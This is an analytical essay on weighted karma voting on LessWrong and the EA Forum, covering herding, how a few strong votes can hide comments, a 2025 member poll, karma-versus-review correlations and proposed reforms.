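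Czynski worries less about who gains voting power than about how scores affect readers. Czynski describes a party game in which players earn points for writing down the same things as one another. If the prompt is "insect", a sensible player writes "spider" because they expect the others to, even if everyone knows that a spider isn't an insect. In the same way, Czynski argues, readers may privately know that famous members can be wrong but still assume that everybody else defers to them. Hiding the scores from yourself doesn't help, because you still assume that others can see them.

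A commenter asked why weighting was to blame, since famous people influence readers anyway. Czynski answered that weighted votes extend famous people's influence from what they write to everything they endorse. Another commenter accepted that this might do harm but said it had to be weighed against any benefit from better-informed votes. A third asked for examples of excellent posts by little-known members that had scored strangely low, and nobody gave any. The person who believes they were the first to propose weighted voting for LessWrong agreed that Czynski had found a big disadvantage, though not necessarily one that outweighs the advantages.

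Giving every vote equal weight would solve only part of this problem. In the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, readers followed an early up-vote even on a site with unweighted votes. Hiding scores from everyone while people vote would probably do more to stop readers from following the crowd than changing the weights would.

### When a few votes hide a comment

The EA Forum takes posts with scores below zero off its front page and collapses comments that fall to −5. Jason worked out two cases in which the forum would collapse a comment that voters had not clearly opposed. He proposed that the forum count no more than a third of the votes on either side as strong when it decides what to hide. The table applies his rule to both cases.

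| Votes on the comment | Score now | Score with equal votes | Score under Jason's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 normal up-votes worth 2 each; strong down-votes of 9, 8 and 7 | −6 | +6 | +5 |
| 4 strong up-votes and 5 strong down-votes, all worth 6 | −6 | −1 | −2 |

In the first case, three people override nine. The nine could respond with strong votes, but they see only the total and may not realise they are the majority. Jason would also require down-votes to outnumber up-votes by a clear margin before the forum hid anything, so the second comment would probably stay visible too.

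MichaelStJules warned that one member with a strong down-vote can push a new post off the front page before many people have seen it. Habryka, citing LessWrong's usage data, replied that this rarely matters there. Many of the most active voters use a page that lists all posts, where a post with negative karma tends to get slightly more attention than one with low positive karma. This is a good reply for LessWrong, but it may not apply to the EA Forum, where MichaelStJules and Arepo both said they mostly read the front page. A down-vote may also leave a post just above zero, where it gets neither front-page prominence nor the attention that a negative score attracts.

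MichaelStJules suggested disabling strong down-votes for a post's first 24 hours. Schubert objected that some posts should disappear quickly and wanted evidence that the delay would do more good than harm.

Authors with heavy votes also begin with an advantage, because the forum automatically gives each new post its author's strong vote. A post by a member with 10 karma starts at 2 points, while one by a member with 10,000 karma starts at 9. This resembles the bonus Slashdot gave to comments by high-karma members, and it applies at the start, when votes matter most. Co-authors' votes are added together, and the member who proposed dropping strong votes recalled a joint post that started with 8 or 9 points.

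That proposal's author also argues that members have no shared idea of when a strong vote is appropriate. Some may use one for every post by a friend, while others think this is unfair. She says she often expresses opinions less forcefully than male friends who are no more certain, and suspects that similar differences affect voting. In the best reply, a member compared the forum to a garden with low walls. Newcomers can climb in, but weighted votes slow the drift towards the standards of the rest of the internet. This supports giving experienced members more weight, but not letting each member decide how often to use strong votes. The forum could drop strong votes and still count experienced members' normal votes double.

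Heavy votes can also help newcomers, if established members choose to use them that way. In 2024, a new member complained of having too little karma to write posts, and Arepo responded by giving both of the member's comments the heaviest vote available.

### Howard's poll

Howard opened the poll on 28 April 2025 with the question "Should people with more forum karma have more powerful votes?" EA Forum members used a slider to show how strongly they agreed or disagreed that vote power should scale with karma. At least 67 people took part. In a sample of twelve who also commented, nine agreed, with strengths from 33% to 90%, and three disagreed, with strengths of 10%, 44% and 90%. The median was 56% agreement.

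These twelve can't represent all the voters, and the voters were a small part of the forum. According to Sarah, who published the results of a survey of forum users, about 4,500 logged-in people used the site each month in the year to September 2023. If the number was similar in 2025, 67 voters would be about 1.5% of them. The voters chose to answer and still used the forum. Jacobs pointed out that members who dislike the karma system may already have left, which would make it look more popular than it is.

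The question also combined whether experienced members should have heavier votes with whether the present differences are the right size. NickLaing thought weight should rise with karma, but that the gap between a veteran's strong vote, worth 8 points, and a new member's, worth 2, was too wide. Sofia Balderson, another supporter, wanted weight to stop growing at some point. Guy Raveh, who disagreed by 44%, was content for people with very little karma to have less power. These three are closer together than their answers suggest, so even a large majority for "agree" wouldn't have shown support for the current vote weights.

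The scores on the comments don't settle the matter either, because they come from weighted votes. Tremlett's defence of the system had 24 points and Jacobs's criticism had 16.

### Checking karma against later opinions

Both forums have asked members to vote again on old posts, which gives some indication of whether posts with high karma have lasting value. LessWrong first did this in its *2018 Review*. Only members with at least 1,000 karma could vote, and 59 of the 430 eligible members evaluated 75 posts from 2018.

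In the discussion *Bounty offered for Analysis of the Results*, one member found a correlation of 0.36 between a post's karma and its total in the review. It rose to 0.43 without one post that voters seemed to have marked down because of its author. The relationship was fairly clear up to about 150 karma but weak above that. One possible explanation for the weakness is that popular posts attracted more votes because they were already popular. Another is that LessWrong counted every vote at the member's full strength until June 2018, which could have inflated some scores. People had also probably read more of the high-karma posts, which would have strengthened the correlation even if those posts were no better.

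*Karma Police* made a similar comparison for the EA Forum. It compared the first 150 posts in the forum's Decade Review, a vote on the most valuable posts of the previous ten years, with a ranking by karma adjusted for the forum's growth. The correlation was 0.47. But more than half of the review's posts were missing from the 371 in the karma ranking, and the analysis gave each missing post a rank of 1,000. Handling them differently could have changed the correlation considerably.

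Neither analysis compares weighted votes with equal ones. LessWrong's later reviews come closer to such a comparison, because members with less than 1,000 karma could take part. In the review of posts from 2020, 211 people voted. High-karma members ranked a draft report on the arrival of advanced AI first, while voters as a whole preferred a tool for estimating the risk of catching Covid. Otherwise the results were very similar, and the only difference in the top ten was that the tenth and eleventh posts swapped places.

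High-karma members' tastes thus seem close to those of other committed members. This weakens both the claim that they impose unusual preferences and the claim that they have much better judgement. The comparison understates any difference because the full group included the high-karma voters. In the previous year's review, 61 of the 88 voters had high karma. People who take the trouble to vote in a review may also be more alike than people who vote on posts as they read them.

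### What equal votes would change

Nobody seems to have published a ranking of either forum's posts that counts all votes equally, although an EA Forum member asked for one in 2022. Neel Nanda explained in Howard's poll that this matters because, if weighting suppresses good ideas, there must be valuable posts with low scores that would have scored highly under equal voting. He expects few such posts.

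Much of the calculation wouldn't require any private data. In 2022, a member who had studied the forum's voting said that it was possible to see how many normal and strong votes each post had received in each direction. A researcher could use those four numbers to work out three scores:

- the actual score, with every vote weighted by karma;
- a score that counts every strong vote as 4 points and every normal vote as 1, whoever cast it;
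- a plain score that counts every vote as 1 point.

On its first day, Arepo's post would have scored 34 by the second method and 13 by the third. The gap between the first and second scores would mostly reflect members' karma, and the gap between the second and third would reflect how strongly they felt. Comparing only the actual and plain scores would mix the two effects. The researcher could then rank each month's posts by each method and count how many of the top 20 changed.

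If the rankings differed, deciding which was better would require people to judge the posts whose positions changed most, without seeing the authors or scores. The judges should include members with little karma and some outside experts, since a panel of veterans might confirm the veterans' votes.

It would be harder to find out how much of the total voting weight a small group holds. One commenter in Howard's poll assumed that at least half of the points on popular posts came from members with the lightest votes, and wanted someone to check. *EA Forum cards*, a site that profiles the forum's authors, obtained the karma of the top 500 members from a public interface. Anyone could look up those totals in the weight table, but that would show only how heavy each member's votes could be. The forums' staff would have to add up the votes members actually cast. If they also grouped those votes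 by the date each voter joined, they could see how much influence the earliest members still have.

The 430 members eligible for LessWrong's first review all had strong votes worth at least 6 points, and the site's team estimated that about 130 such members read a post in a typical week. So a fairly small group could have had a large effect on the ranking, but nobody can tell whether it did without figures for everyone else's votes.

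### Proposed repairs

Some members would base vote weight on average karma instead of total karma. MichaelStJules suggested dividing a member's karma by the number of votes received, and adjusting the result for people with few votes so that one popular comment wouldn't give its author a heavy vote. Dividing by votes instead of posts avoids penalising people who write about subjects that few others read about.

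Charles He replied that members would aim for spectacular successes and avoid modest, useful comments. MichaelStJules agreed that the rule might reward people for pleasing a small group of enthusiasts who use strong votes. The rule would also preserve part of the early-member advantage. Suppose two people each receive 100 normal up-votes, one from veterans and the other from newcomers. The first would average 2 and the second 1, even if their posts were equally good. The average would have to count every vote equally to avoid this.

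Charles He preferred to give less weight to repeated votes from the same people and more to upvotes from members who don't usually vote for the author. This would weaken mutual up-voting, but MichaelStJules worried that it would also make minority views less visible, since their few supporters tend to vote for one another.

A simpler fix is to cap vote weight, perhaps at 1,000 karma, as MichaelDickens suggested. If the current table stopped there, the heaviest vote would be worth 6 points instead of 16. Newcomers would gain much less, because vote weight rises fastest at low karma.

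Other members want to choose how heavy each vote is. A member whose normal vote is worth 2 points can't give just 1, so even mild disapproval can push a comment below zero. Habryka considered letting people click several times to build up a vote to their maximum, but found the design too complicated. Finer control would help careful members, several of whom say they avoid strong votes because they count for so much more than normal ones. It wouldn't restrain people who always vote at full strength. That would take a limit, such as the monthly allowance of strong votes that one member proposed.

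Members also down-vote well-argued opinions they dislike. Separating votes on quality from votes on agreement would address this problem, and both forums now have a separate agreement vote on comments, which doesn't affect the author's karma. Jacobs's complaints in 2025 suggest that people still use ordinary votes to punish opponents, since an agreement vote doesn't make a comment less visible or reduce anyone's voting power.

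*Improving on the Karma System* proposes replacing karma on LessWrong with a quality rating of up to five stars and a separate button for thanking the author. Members would earn more weight for their ratings by rating well, not by posting. Moderators would carefully assess a random selection of posts, and the site would transfer weight from members whose ratings were far from the moderators' to those whose ratings were close. Each post would start with two artificial ratings, 1.75 and 3.75, each with a weight of 1. If a member with a weight of 2 then gave the post five stars, its average would rise from 2.75 to about 3.9.

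This would stop voting power from depending on a member's popularity as a writer. It would also supply the outside signal that most forums lack, but that signal would be the moderators' opinion, so members could gain weight by learning what moderators like. New members would start with no weight, while existing members would receive some for their past votes. Unlike a head start in karma, this one would shrink if their ratings turned out to be poor. LessWrong's team objected to star ratings for a more practical reason, that many people are used to giving five stars to anything acceptable.

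*Karma Police* suggests ranking EA Forum posts by a forecast of how well each will do in the next review. Forecasters would then have a reason to look beyond a post's early popularity, but they would still be predicting the opinions of the same community.

In *Possible changes to EA, a big upvoted list*, a 2023 collection of suggested reforms, Jason proposed a "Use Democratic Karma" setting that would let readers choose to see scores that count everyone's votes equally. Other readers could keep the weighted scores, and anyone could see how the two rankings differed. Czynski's objection to hiding scores would apply here too, because readers who chose equal votes would know that most others still saw the weighted ranking. According to Sarah, about half of the forum's traffic comes from people who aren't logged in, and they would presumably see the default ranking.
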